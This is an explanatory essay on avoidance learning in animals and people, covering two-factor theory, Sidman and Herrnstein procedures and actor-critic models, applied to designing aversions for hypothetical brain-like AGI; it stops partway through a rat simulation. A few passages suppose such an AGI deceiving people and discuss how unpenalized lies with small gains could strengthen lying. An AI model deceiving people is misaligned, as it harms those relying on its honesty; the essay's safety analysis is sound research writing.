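# Persistent avoidance learning and the design of innate aversions for brain-like AGI

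## Avoidance, learned fear and innate aversions: the basic ideas

In avoidance learning, an animal or person learns to act in a way that prevents an expected unpleasant event. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly by giving electric shocks to dogs and rats. Clinicians care about it because avoidance that persists after the danger has passed is a central feature of many mental disorders. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoid anything that might be contaminated, for example, and people with social phobia turn down invitations. As Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) note in their review *Avoidance learning*, such avoidance can also keep people from encountering information that would correct their fear. More recently, this research has become relevant to artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that engineers will one day build an AI that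 learns in roughly the way the brain does, and those engineers would have to decide what it should find unpleasant.

### The two-compartment box

The standard experiment uses a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. The experimenter puts a dog or a rat on one side and sounds a tone. Some seconds later, an electric current runs through the floor on that side. In the first trials, the animal scrambles about until it happens to cross the barrier to the safe side, which ends the shock. Over further trials it crosses sooner and sooner, until it crosses during the tone, before the current comes on. In the usual arrangement, crossing also switches off the tone, and no shock follows.

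Psychologists class the early crossings as escape and the late ones as avoidance, although they look alike. Escape ends an unpleasant event that has already begun, while avoidance prevents one that the animal has reason to expect. The tone is the warning signal, a stimulus that precedes the unpleasant event. Experimenters have no access to the animal's feelings, so they judge what is unpleasant from its behaviour. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, counted a stimulus as punishing if an animal will learn new escape or avoidance responses that end or prevent it, and if the animal would choose no stimulus over it. Which stimuli qualify depends on the species, and he remarked that a toy snake frightens a monkey but has no effect on a rat.

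Crossing the barrier is active avoidance because the animal prevents the shock by doing something, whereas in passive avoidance it does so by holding back from an action. A common passive avoidance test also uses a box with two compartments, one brightly lit and one dark. Rats prefer the dark, so when the experimenter opens the door between the compartments, the rat enters the dark one and gets a shock. After that, it tends to stay in the light.

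Solomon described active avoidance training as teaching an animal what to do, and punishment as teaching it what not to do. In active avoidance training, the experimenter specifies exactly which response will prevent the shock, but any behaviour can lead up to the shock. In punishment, the experimenter specifies the forbidden act, and the animal can do anything else instead. Solomon added that punishment works much better when the animal has a rewarded alternative. In preliminary observations in his laboratory, experimenters swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but would starve if offered only horsemeat.

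Escape and avoidance also seem to differ in their biology. The evidence comes from the elevated T-maze, a raised platform with one walled arm and two open ones. The maze requires no shock, because rats fear heights and open spaces without training. Over repeated trials, a rat stays longer and longer in the walled arm, which is passive avoidance. When the experimenter places it in an open arm, it runs to the walled one, which is escape. Krypotos and colleagues report that diazepam, a common anxiety medicine, impairs avoidance but not escape, whereas compounds that typically provoke panic attacks strengthen escape.

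If the experimenter disconnects the current but keeps sounding the tone, an animal's learned fear of the tone normally fades. Psychologists call this extinction, the decline of a learned reaction when the event the animal has learned to expect no longer comes. Extinction is less straightforward in avoidance, because an animal that crosses at every tone experiences the same events whether the current is on or off.

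### Learning what follows and learning what to do

The animal in the box has to learn that the tone predicts a shock and that crossing the barrier prevents it.

Pavlovian learning is learning that one event predicts another. It is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome that had regularly come before food. The food arrived whether or not the dogs salivated. Instrumental learning is learning that an action has a certain result. Early researchers thought avoidance was a purely Pavlovian reflex. The dogs of Pavlov's contemporary Vladimir Bekhterev bent a leg at a signal for shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. But bending a leg is a voluntary movement that the experimenter chose, and in avoidance experiments it prevents the shock. Neither is true of salivation, so avoidance had to involve instrumental learning too.

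The two kinds of learning can work against each other. Pigeons will peck at a light that regularly precedes food, and many go on pecking even when every peck cancels the food. According to *Safety out of control*, Lloyd and Dayan's (2016) review of how the brain handles threats, the Pavlovian response often wins such conflicts. Animals automatically tend to hold back and withdraw from threatening signals, which may help or hinder them depending on whether safety requires keeping still or jumping a barrier.

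The instrumental half of avoidance long puzzled psychologists. An animal repeats an action because of what the action brings. A rat that presses a lever for food gets food, but when a dog crosses the barrier in time, nothing happens to it. The behaviourists who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century rejected the seemingly natural explanation that the dog crosses because crossing prevents the shock, since this explained behaviour by an event that had not occurred. Moreover, a great many things fail to happen to a dog at any moment, and most of these non-events teach it nothing. Some theorists instead proposed a reward that does occur, the drop in fear when the tone stops.

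A more general way in is to notice that the absence of a shock matters only to an animal that expects one. Learning theorists express this with a simple rule:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

*V* is the learner's current estimate of how good or bad the consequences of the tone will be. *r* is the outcome it then receives. The difference between the two, *r* − *V*, is the prediction error, and *α*, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single trial shifts the estimate. Suppose a shock counts as −1, an uneventful trial counts as 0, and *α* is 0.2. An animal that has never met the tone starts with *V* = 0, and its first shocked trial gives:

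*V* ← 0 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0) = −0.2

More shocks push *V* towards −1, in smaller and smaller steps as the shock becomes less surprising. If a trial passes without a shock when *V* is −0.2, the prediction error is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so the absence of a shock produces a positive error. This does not yet explain avoidance, because the rule describes only how predictions change and does not include actions.

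The actor-critic model is a learning algorithm from computer science with two parts. The critic uses prediction errors to learn how good or bad each situation is. The actor uses the same errors to learn which response to make in each situation. A response becomes more likely when things turn out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when they turn out worse. Lloyd and Dayan describe substantial evidence that brief changes in the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons resemble the model's prediction errors when the outcome is a reward. They are more cautious about punishment, because they say learning and behaviour are much less well understood there.

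### Brain-like AGI

If the brain learns from error signals of this kind, an engineer might build a machine that does the same. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of intelligent things people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that would use algorithms similar to the brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has written the most detailed account of what it would involve and what could go wrong.

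In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which is more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the rest, and the genome specifies its circuits. Some of these circuits produce behaviour directly. For example, mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a swooping bird, and makes the mouse run. Other circuits send teaching signals to the Learning Subsystem, above all a reward signal. In Byrnes's view, the squirrel cortex and the human cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms,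 and squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to seek status largely because their brainstems reward different things.

The reward function is the fixed part of a learning agent that produces the reward signal by scoring what happens as good or bad. In people it consists of the innate drives. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that every human desire, including the desires for compassion and justice, derives from it directly or indirectly. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have a slot in their source code for such a function and could put whatever they chose in it. Byrnes worries that nobody knows what to put there so that the resulting AGI would care whether people live or die.

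Byrnes does not expect human drives to appear in an AGI by themselves. Some innate drives, probably including curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence to develop, and developers will include those because an AGI won't work without them. He thinks the social instincts behind guilt, love and loyalty are not necessary, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and are still competent. He thinks the same of pain. On this view, an AGI would dislike being damaged, or damaging others, only if someone worked out how to build that in.

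Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly holds that it does. Steven Pinker, most other evolutionary psychologists and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum hold that evolution has given it specialised structure. If the cortex has some innate concepts, evolution could have attached good and bad to them directly, and an engineer designing aversions could hope to copy this method. If the cortex starts blank, the fixed part of the brain has to rely on cruder cues.

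The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents Byrnes's theory sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk, but calls it far from validated in its details. As evidence for the theory, he cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had encoded most of its specific instructions there.

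No one has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes, who works on how to make one safe, puts its arrival 5 to 25 years away but says it could come sooner or later. Marblestone finds that brain-like AGI overlaps substantially with the route to AGI proposed by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who does not believe that large language models will lead there. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both draw on the brain in their work on AI, share the picture of a large learning part and a small innate one. The language models behind today's chatbots are a different kind of system because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, so findings about them can at best suggest analogies for brain-like AGI. Marblestone concedes that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain will have little to offer AI safety.

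### Innate and learned aversions

An innate aversion here is a negative term in the reward function. Pain is the clearest human example, since nobody has to learn that a burn is bad. A child who touches a hot stove learns to dislike the stove, and may come to dislike the hiss of the gas or the whole kitchen, but these dislikes exist only because the burn was bad to begin with. In the two-compartment box, the shock corresponds to the burn and the tone to the stove.

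In the learning rule, an innate aversion appears in *r*, the score the agent receives, and a learned dislike appears in *V*, the estimate the agent revises. Experience can keep raising or lowering *V* indefinitely, but the scoring that produces *r* stays as evolution or the programmer left it. This distinction is somewhat less sharp in animals. Solomon noted that they can adapt to a punishment, so that an intense punisher becomes somewhat less effective with repeated use. A programmer could make the distinction as sharp as desired.

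Innate aversions are also limited in what they can be about. The genome can build a detector for tissue damage, or for the sight of a drop underfoot, because the relevant signals reach the brainstem in the same form in every member of the species. It cannot do this for debt or popularity, because each cortex forms those concepts for itself and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Byrnes says that if the Steering Subsystem is to react to such a concept, there must be some explanation of how the information reaches it. Deception and most kinds of harm seem to be concepts of this sort.

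Suppose a designer does manage to write a penalty for harming or deceiving people into the reward function of a brain-like AGI. The penalty would apply only when the AGI harmed or deceived someone. The rest of the time, the AGI would have to rely on what it had learned from those occasions, as the dog relies on the tone. This would be a form of passive avoidance, in which the AGI learns what not to do. The better it learned, the more rarely it would be penalized. This raises the question of whether the avoidance would last through long stretches without a penalty. It is also unclear whether the avoidance would cover the right things, so that it included a misleading half-truth the designer never thought of but not a novel, a bluff in a card game or a secret kept for a friend.

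## The two-factor theory of avoidance

The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer (1947), in *On the dual nature of learning*, proposed that a dog in the two-compartment box crosses the barrier to get away from the tone. On this view the late crossings, which look like avoidance of the shock, are really escapes from a signal that the dog has learned to fear. The theory comes down to five premises:

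1. The warning signal regularly comes before the shock, so the animal comes to fear the signal. This is Pavlovian learning.
2. Fear is unpleasant.
3. A response that ends the signal, or takes the animal away from it, reduces the fear.
4. The reduction in fear strengthens the response. This is instrumental learning.
5. The missing shock is a by-product, and plays no part in strengthening the response.

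The two factors are the two kinds of learning. A consequence reinforces a response if it makes the animal more likely to repeat that response, and Mowrer held that relief from fear reinforces avoidance.

Behaviourists wanted an answer of this kind because of how they thought reinforcement worked. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911), an animal becomes likelier to repeat a response if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it. The end of the tone can meet this condition because it comes just as the dog crosses, whereas a missing shock does not happen at any particular moment. The theory also suited the psychologist Clark Hull's influential view that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger, because fear could count as another drive. Jowaisas (1977), in *The Behavior of Pigeons Under Free-Operant Schedules of Shock Avoidance*, sees the second factor as a conservative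 repair that let psychologists keep their assumption that learning links events close together in time, when the facts of avoidance might have led them to question it.

In Mowrer's theory, the dog crosses because crossing brings relief, but it fears the tone just because tone and shock have come together. Neal Miller, a contemporary of Mowrer's, offered a simpler theory in which fear reduction reinforced both kinds of learning. Mowrer's theory became the popular one, both in the laboratory and among clinicians, and Krypotos and colleagues judge that it fitted the data better.

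### Ending the signal and preventing the shock

In the usual procedure, crossing the barrier both ends the warning signal and prevents the shock, so the animal could be learning from either effect. In the 1950s Leon Kamin separated the two in an experiment with four groups of rats in a two-compartment box. Crossing during the signal ended the signal and prevented the shock for one group, only ended the signal for the second, only prevented the shock for the third, and did neither for the fourth. According to Minnesota State University Moorhead's course notes, *Psy 342 Learning & Memory*, only the rats that could do both learned to avoid to any significant extent.

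The notes present this experiment as support for Mowrer, but only half of the result supports him. Rats that could prevent the shock but not end the signal did poorly, which counts against the view that the missing shock reinforces crossing. However, rats that could end the signal and still got the shock also did poorly, although on Mowrer's premises the end of the signal should have rewarded them each time. A defender of Mowrer can plausibly answer that these rats learned to fear crossing because a shock regularly followed it. In that case, relief keeps reinforcing crossing only if the shock stays away, so the absence of the shock is more than a by-product.

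Another experiment varied how long the signal continued after the response. The animals avoided the shock on more than 80% of trials when the signal stopped immediately, but on fewer than 10% when it stopped 10 seconds later. This fits the idea that the end of the signal is the reward, since rewards are generally less effective when delayed. It also fits the idea that the end of the signal merely gave the animal feedback about which response had worked.

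Kamin's result does not hold in general. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which animals readily learned to avoid even though the signal continued after the response. These results conflict with the premise that the response has to end the signal. Krypotos and colleagues suggest that other changes that follow the response, in the surroundings or in the animal's own sensations, can come to indicate safety.

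Exposure therapy offers evidence on the premise that relief strengthens whatever response produced it. In this therapy, a therapist repeatedly confronts a patient with the feared thing so that the fear will decline. Therapists who followed two-factor theory kept patients in the situation until their fear had come down, because they expected the relief of leaving while still terrified to teach patients to flee next time. But in the studies that Krypotos and colleagues cite, patients improved by similar amounts whether their fear was high or low when the exposure ended. Overall improvement only indirectly measures how strong the urge to flee has become, but the relief of leaving did not do the harm that the theory led therapists to expect.

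### Avoidance without a warning signal

In 1953 Murray Sidman published a procedure that seemed to remove the signal, since no tone or light warns of the shocks. The experimenter gives a rat brief shocks at a fixed short interval, say every 10 seconds, for as long as it does nothing. Each response, such as a lever press, postpones the next shock until a fixed time after that response, say 30 seconds. The delays do not add up, so a rat that presses ten times in quick succession postpones the shock no further than the last press alone would. With these settings, a rat that presses at least once every 30 seconds never gets a shock, while one that does nothing gets six a minute. Jowaisas reports that animals typically learn to respond at moderate rates when the delay after a response is around 30 seconds and the interval between shocks is somewhat shorter.

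Defenders of two-factor theory replied that the rat has its own warning signal, the passage of time, which takes the place of the tone. Shocks in Sidman's procedure come at regular times, so the internal sensations that go with having just pressed the lever are never close to a shock, while those that go with having pressed it almost 30 seconds ago are. A rat with some sense of elapsed time would therefore grow more afraid as the interval passed, and pressing the lever would restart the interval and bring relief.

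If this reply is right that fear builds up over the interval, a rat should press mostly towards the end, when pressing brings the most relief. In 1954, Sidman examined the times between successive presses and found no such concentration. He argued that rats developed a sense of timing only after long training, if at all, and avoided effectively without it.

Douglas Anger objected in 1963 that Sidman had used the wrong statistic. Jowaisas illustrates the objection with an invented case in which a rat makes 100 presses, spread evenly so that 10 fall in each second of a 10-second interval. The share of presses is the same in every second, which looks like a rat with no sense of time. But a rat can press in the ninth second only if it has not already pressed in the first eight. By then 80 of the 100 presses have happened, so the rat has had only 20 chances to press in the ninth second and has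 taken 10 of them. The chance of a press, given that the rat has waited that long, is:

10 / (100 − 80) = 0.5

The probability of pressing is 10 out of 100, or 0.1, in the first second and 10 out of 30, or about 0.33, in the eighth, so this rat is more likely to press the longer it has waited. When Anger recalculated Sidman's data this way, he found that the probability of pressing was consistently and considerably higher late in the interval, even early in training.

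Anger's correction showed that rats keep track of time but, as he recognised, it did not show that fear makes them press. A rat may also wait to save effort, since a few well-spaced presses prevent as many shocks as many quick ones. Jowaisas tried to separate the explanations with two pigeons that pressed a treadle to postpone shock for 20 seconds, over more than 120 sessions of 100 minutes each. If timed fear produces avoidance, the timing should appear no later than the avoidance. Both birds avoided shock efficiently before they showed a clear tendency to respond late in the interval, and that tendency kept sharpening until about the hundredth session. Jowaisas took this as evidence for the effort-saving explanation. However, the study had only two birds, and a pigeon could fear elapsed time before its fear was precise enough to show in the pattern of its responses.

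### Shocks at random times

The hidden clock depends on shocks that come at regular times. Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, therefore made the shocks irregular. Every two seconds, a device either shocked the rat or did not, at random. After each shock the probability was 0.3, or an average of nine shocks a minute. A response lowered it to 0.1, or three a minute, until the next shock reset it to 0.3. Further responses during the low-probability period had no effect.

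No response in this procedure guaranteed the rat any time without shock. About one time in ten, a shock came within two seconds of an effective response, and a rat that did nothing could by chance go a long time without a shock. Responding only lengthened the average wait for the next shock, which was about 7 seconds after a shock and 20 seconds after an effective response.

The rats learned anyway. Herrnstein and Hineline obtained 15 learning curves from 16 animals, and the curves varied in when they began to rise and how quickly they rose. The more a response lowered the rate of shocks, the faster the rats responded. The probability of responding did not rise with the time since the last response or shock, so the rats did not seem to be timing their responses. When Herrnstein and Hineline changed the procedure so that responding no longer affected the shocks, the rats that had gained least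 from responding went on longest, some for as many as 20,000 responses. The smaller the benefit of responding, the longer it takes to notice that the benefit is gone, which is a milder version of the reason successful avoidance outlasts the danger.

Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a reduction in the rate of shocks is enough to maintain avoidance. Herrnstein made this the basis of a one-factor theory, which he defended in a 1969 review. According to this theory, animals respond because responding leads to fewer shocks, and there is no need to assume that fear comes in between. The theory restored the common-sense explanation that behaviourists had rejected, and made it respectable by appealing to a change in the rate of shocks instead of a shock that did not happen. It also gave up the assumption that reinforcement has to follow a response closely, because a rate is defined only over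 a period of time.

Two-factor theorists could reply that the rat can still use its recent experience as a cue. Having just been shocked feels different from having just pressed a lever, and in this procedure the next shock can be expected sooner after a shock than after a press. A rat could therefore be more afraid after a shock than after a press, and pressing would relieve its fear. Herrnstein and Hineline anticipated this reply. Jowaisas quotes their answer that the theory could survive only by supposing "covert stimuli whose properties vary in concert with the changes in shock rate". They thought this would make the theory impossible to disprove, because a theorist could always suppose such a stimulus wherever animals learned to avoid.

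The objection is strong but goes a little too far. A rat can plainly tell whether it has just pressed a lever, so only the fear is invented, not the stimulus. Testing for that fear would require an independent measure of it, and this is where two-factor theory was weakest. The usual outward signs of fear do not consistently accompany avoidance, and animals often go on avoiding when they no longer seem afraid. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, the theory's defenders responded by redefining fear as a central state or an expectation, which need not show in the body. That removes the conflict with the evidence, but it also makes fear harder to measure and brings the theory closer to the claim that the animal expects a shock.

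Evidence against the one-factor theory soon appeared. In Herrnstein and Hineline's procedure, a response lowered the rate of shocks, but it also delayed the next one, on average. In 1970, Hineline tested delay alone. Every 20 seconds, a lever came out of the wall. A rat got a shock at the eighth second if it did nothing and at the eighteenth if it pressed in time. Either way it got one shock every 20 seconds, so pressing could not reduce the rate. All the rats learned to press, typically on about 85% of trials. When Hineline changed the timing so that a press delayed the shock but also started the next trial sooner, which raised the shock rate, none of them kept pressing.

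Gardner and Lewis found in 1976 that rats will even accept more shocks in return for a long enough delay. Their rats got shocks at irregular times, two a minute on average. A response changed the stimulus conditions for three minutes, during which the rat got as many shocks as it would have had otherwise, but all within six seconds. When these shocks began 165 seconds after the response, the rats spent about 95% of their time in the three-minute periods. When they began after 10 seconds, the rats spent less than 20%. Gardner and Lewis then set the delay at 156 seconds and increased the number of shocks. Rats that got one and a half times or twice as many shocks as they would have had by doing nothing still spent 80 to 90% of their time in the periods with the delay. When the number tripled, one rat of three kept choosing the delay. None of the control rats, which got the extra shocks without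 the delay, responded at a similar rate.

So animals put great weight on when the next shock comes and do not simply minimise the number of shocks, much as people postpone a visit to the dentist even though it means more drilling. This fits a fear theory fairly well, because in Gardner and Lewis's experiment the response produced a visible change that the rats could associate with more than two minutes without shocks. It also fits a version of Herrnstein's theory in which later shocks count for less. William Baum, a behaviour analyst who shares Herrnstein's preference for explanations in terms of rates over time, has argued that no experiment can decide between that approach and one built on single responses and the events close to them in time. He sees the two as different frameworks and thinks one has to choose between them by plausibility and elegance. The experiments ruled out some particular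 claims on each side, but neither side has had to give up its framework.

### Responses that animals already have

How quickly an animal learns to avoid shock depends greatly on which response it must make. Robert Bolles used this to attack an assumption shared by Mowrer and Herrnstein. Both explained how a consequence strengthens a response, and their theories implied that the choice of response should not much matter. But rats learn to avoid shock far sooner by running than by moving their tails, and much faster by running in a wheel than by rearing up in the same wheel. Pigeons are hard to teach to avoid shock by pecking, although they peck for food all day.

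Bolles argued in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970) that fear narrows an animal's behaviour to a small set of defensive reactions its species has evolved, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, so a frightened animal does not try out responses at random. A sudden strong shock makes a pigeon run or fly, and it can't peck a key while doing either. When experimenters instead used pulses of shock that gradually grew stronger, pigeons tended to attack, which involves pecking, and could learn to avoid the shock by pecking a key.

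Bolles also objected that the two-factor theory doesn't fit life outside the laboratory. It requires an animal to meet the danger at least once, and usually several times, before learning to avoid it, and an owl would kill a mouse that needed several encounters to learn. He argued that defensive reactions don't need reinforcement. The animal only has to learn that a stimulus predicts something bad, and the reaction follows. Responses outside this set come later, after the shock has punished the natural reactions one after another and the animal does something else.

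Bolles's theory explains why Kamin's result was not general. According to the Oxford University Press summary, ending the warning signal is unimportant when the animal can avoid with a natural defensive reaction. When the response is less natural, learning depends more on some feedback after it. A 1973 experiment by Lambert, Bersh, Hineline and Smith fits the same pattern, though it tested a reduction in shocks, not the end of a warning signal. A response brought one shock immediately but cancelled five later ones. Rats learned to run between compartments, but they learned to press a lever only if pressing also let them escape shocks.

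Bolles's theory also has gaps. Fear comes in degrees, and he did not say how much fear narrows an animal's behaviour to its defensive reactions. Rats also learn unnatural responses, and they learn them faster when the response gets them to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. That is hard to explain if nothing reinforces avoidance.

Krypotos and colleagues tested whether people can acquire a tendency to avoid something without reinforcement. Participants saw pictures of two geometrical objects, one always followed by a shock and the other never. The experimenters then removed the shock electrodes and gave participants a reaction-time task in which their responses stood for approaching or avoiding the objects. Participants were quicker to avoid the object that had been paired with shock and to approach the other than to do the reverse. Nothing in the task could have reinforced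 avoidance, because no shock could come and the responses did not remove the picture or shorten its time on the screen. The participants had acquired the tendency from the pairings alone, like the pigeons that peck at a signal for food.

They had only acquired a difference in speed, though, and people who are quicker to move away from a picture will not necessarily give anything up to avoid it. The experiment shows that Pavlovian learning pushes people towards avoidance before any response has brought a benefit, but not that this push is enough to keep someone indoors for years.

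Some avoidance doesn't even require pairing a warning signal with an unpleasant event. Mice and deer avoid places that smell of certain components of predators' urine even if they have never met the predator, although nobody has yet shown a similar effect in people. Evolution has thus given animals responses to danger as well as a dislike of it. A negative term in the reward function of a brain-like AGI would supply only the dislike. Unless its designers also gave it some equivalent of freezing or fleeing, the AGI would have to learn what to do from the consequences of its actions, like the rat at the lever.

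### Which premises survive

Psychologists agree that animals come to fear a warning signal. Most would now count almost anything that predicts the shock as a signal, including elapsed time and the animal's own behaviour, and would regard fear as an expectation as much as a racing heart. Few have questioned that fear is unpleasant, but if fear can be just an expectation, it is less obvious that it is always unpleasant.

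The premises about relief are only partly correct. Animals do learn responses that end a warning signal, and for an unnatural response like pressing a lever, this or similar feedback may be close to essential. But they also learn to avoid when the response leaves the signal on, and natural defensive reactions may need no reinforcement to get started. Relief from fear is therefore one of the things that can strengthen avoidance, whereas Mowrer's theory requires it to be the only one.

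The evidence is strongest against the premise that the missing shock is a by-product of ending the signal. Kamin's rats learned little when ending the signal did not prevent the shock, and rats in the later experiments learned to respond even when responding only reduced the number of shocks or delayed them. So what happens to the shock does affect learning. Mowrer denied this because he held that an event that does not occur cannot act on an animal. The idea of prediction error answers his objection, since an animal that expects a shock can learn from its absence.

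## Avoidance as learning from prediction errors and from expectations

In 2010 the psychologist Tiago Maia used prediction errors to repair two-factor theory. He argued that the actor-critic model explains whatever two-factor theory explains, in much the same way. He also argued that, because of small differences between the two, only the model predicts that avoidance continues after the shocks have stopped.

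The difficulty he wanted to remove affects every theory in which reinforcement keeps behaviour going. As *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, a 2006 study of the human brain, describes it, a person who successfully avoids an unpleasant outcome no longer experiences any explicit reinforcement, so the behaviour should rapidly extinguish. Mowrer's appeal to relief only postpones the problem. If the shock never comes again, the animal gradually stops fearing the tone, so it has no reason to cross the barrier and gets no relief from doing so.

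### Fear in the critic, jumping in the actor

The simple learning rule compares an outcome with a prediction. To cover actions, the model must also count where an action leads, because a dog that jumps the barrier gets nothing at that moment except a change of situation. The prediction error, *δ*, therefore becomes:

*δ* = *r* + *V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

Here *r* is the immediate outcome, and *V* is the critic's estimate of how good or bad a situation is, counting what will follow it. Both parts of the model learn from the same error:

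Critic: *V*(present situation) ← *V*(present situation) + *α* × *δ*

Actor: *P*(response) ← *P*(response) + *β* × *δ*

*P* is the actor's preference for the response the animal has just made in that situation, and *β* is the actor's learning rate. A higher preference makes a response more likely but not certain. In the usual version, the chance of each response is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its preference, so two responses with equal preferences are equally likely, and a gap of 3 gives odds of about 95 to 5.

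The actor-critic model includes both of Mowrer's factors. The critic learns a negative value for the tone, corresponding to fear, through Pavlovian conditioning from what follows the tone. Leaving the tone produces a positive prediction error, corresponding to relief, which strengthens the response that led to it.

Suppose a dog can only stay or jump when the tone sounds. A shock counts as −1, the safe side has a value of 0, and jumping carries no penalty. *α* is 0.5, *β* is 1, and the tone's value and both preferences start at 0. The dog happens to stay on the first two trials and jumps from then on.

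| Trial | Response | Outcome | Error | Value of the tone afterwards | Preference for staying | Preference for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | jump | 0 | +0.75 | −0.375 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | jump | 0 | +0.375 | −0.19 | −1.5 | 1.125 |
| 5 | jump | 0 | +0.19 | −0.09 | −1.5 | 1.31 |
| after many jumps | jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

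The second shock produces a smaller error than the first because the dog half expects it. On the third trial the dog jumps, moving from a situation worth −0.75 to one worth 0, and this improvement strengthens its preference for jumping. Each further jump brings half as much relief as the one before because the critic is learning that the tone no longer leads to anything bad. The preference for jumping climbs towards 1.5 while the tone's value returns to 0. From then on every error is 0, and the dog jumps on about 95% of trials.

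So the habit remains after the fear has gone. In Mowrer's theory, fear drives the dog's response, so a dog without fear should stop responding. In the actor-critic model, fear is needed only to learn the response. Afterwards the actor chooses by its stored preferences, which a prediction error of 0 leaves unchanged. The absence of relief is not a punishment, because a response weakens only when the outcome is worse than the critic predicted. This fits the observation that animals often keep avoiding when they no longer seem afraid.

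The model also explains why Kamin's rats learned little when they could end the signal but still got the shock, a result that was awkward for Mowrer. The situation after crossing also acquired a negative value, because a shock followed there too. Crossing therefore took the rats from one bad situation to another, and the prediction error was small. The rats that could prevent the shock but not end the signal also learned poorly, and they are harder to explain. How fast the model learns in their case depends on whether it treats the signal after crossing as a different situation from the signal before crossing, which the modeler must decide because the equations don't specify it.

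### When the shocks stop

If the experimenter disconnects the current, the effect on the model's behaviour depends on when this happens. Right after the second shock, the tone's value is −0.75. A dog that stays on the next trial gets no shock, and the error of +0.75 strengthens staying exactly as it would have strengthened jumping. The chance of a jump on the following trial falls from 82% to 68%. After long training, the tone's value is back at 0. The dog still stays about one time in twenty, but the critic predicts no shock and none comes, so the error is 0 and the dog's behaviour doesn't change, however often this happens. Staying without a shock therefore strengthens staying only while the tone's value is negative.

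If the current is still on, failing to jump strengthens avoidance instead. One shock after long training lowers the tone's value to −0.5 and the preference for staying to −2.5. The jumps that follow bring relief again, and the dog comes to jump on more than 99% of trials.

The habit lasts forever only if jumping takes no effort. Suppose the effort of each jump counts as a reward of −0.1. The tone's value then settles at −0.1, so a dog that stays and isn't shocked does slightly better than predicted. The error of +0.1 strengthens staying. It also raises the tone's value, which makes the next few jumps slightly worse than predicted. In this example, the dog becomes as likely to stay as to jump after roughly a hundred trials with the current off.

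The same arithmetic applies to passive avoidance if staying represents a forbidden act and jumping represents refraining from it. A hypothetical brain-like AGI that learned this way and was penalized twice for deceiving someone would come to refrain out of habit, and the habit could persist after the penalties stopped. But deception often benefits the deceiver, and even a small gain from an unpenalized lie would produce a small positive prediction error and strengthen lying. In this model, avoidance lasts indefinitely only if refraining means giving up no gain.

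A more realistic model divides the waiting time into steps. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Michael Moutoussis published in 2008 with Richard Bentall, Jonathan Williams and Peter Dayan. After a light comes on, an animal that stays on the dangerous side moves through a series of states and gets a shock in the sixth, about 10 seconds after the light. It can jump to safety before then for a small penalty.

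In the simulation, the experimenter at first prevents jumping, and the shocks give negative values to all the states that precede them. Once the model can jump, it soon does so from the first state. The value of that state then rises, because the state now leads to safety. The model rarely enters the later states, so their values stay almost as negative as they were. An agent like this can avoid calmly at the signal and still fear what follows it almost as much as before. The dog in the two-response example doesn't keep such a fear, because its tone is a single state whose value rises with every jump.

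Avoidance in this model eventually stops by itself. Occasionally the model jumps a little late, for example from the third state, four seconds in. No shock follows, so the third state becomes somewhat less bad and the model stays there more often. The jumps come later and later until they stop. The rodents whose behaviour the model was meant to match follow the same course. They first received shocks they could not avoid, and then the experimenters made avoidance possible and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals still jumped sooner and sooner, and they kept jumping for many more. After 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

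In these models, whether avoidance lasts forever or only for a long time therefore depends on how much effort the response takes and how many frightening steps lie between the signal and the shock.

### Rats that learn avoidance too well

Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, used an actor-critic model to explain why some animals are more prone to avoidance than others. Researchers study vulnerability to anxiety in Wistar-Kyoto rats, an inbred strain that withdraws from challenges and reacts strongly to stress. These rats learn to avoid shocks faster than ordinary Sprague-Dawley rats, and are slower to stop avoiding when the shocks end. They also lack warm-up, the temporary drop in avoidance that Sprague-Dawley rats show at the start of a session after avoiding well at the end of the previous one.

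In the experiments, a tone sounds for 60 seconds, after which shocks come every 3 seconds. Pressing a lever during the tone ends it and prevents the shocks. The simulated rat chooses among 100 possible actions, one of which is pressing the lever. A shock counts as −4, and a press counts as −0.2.

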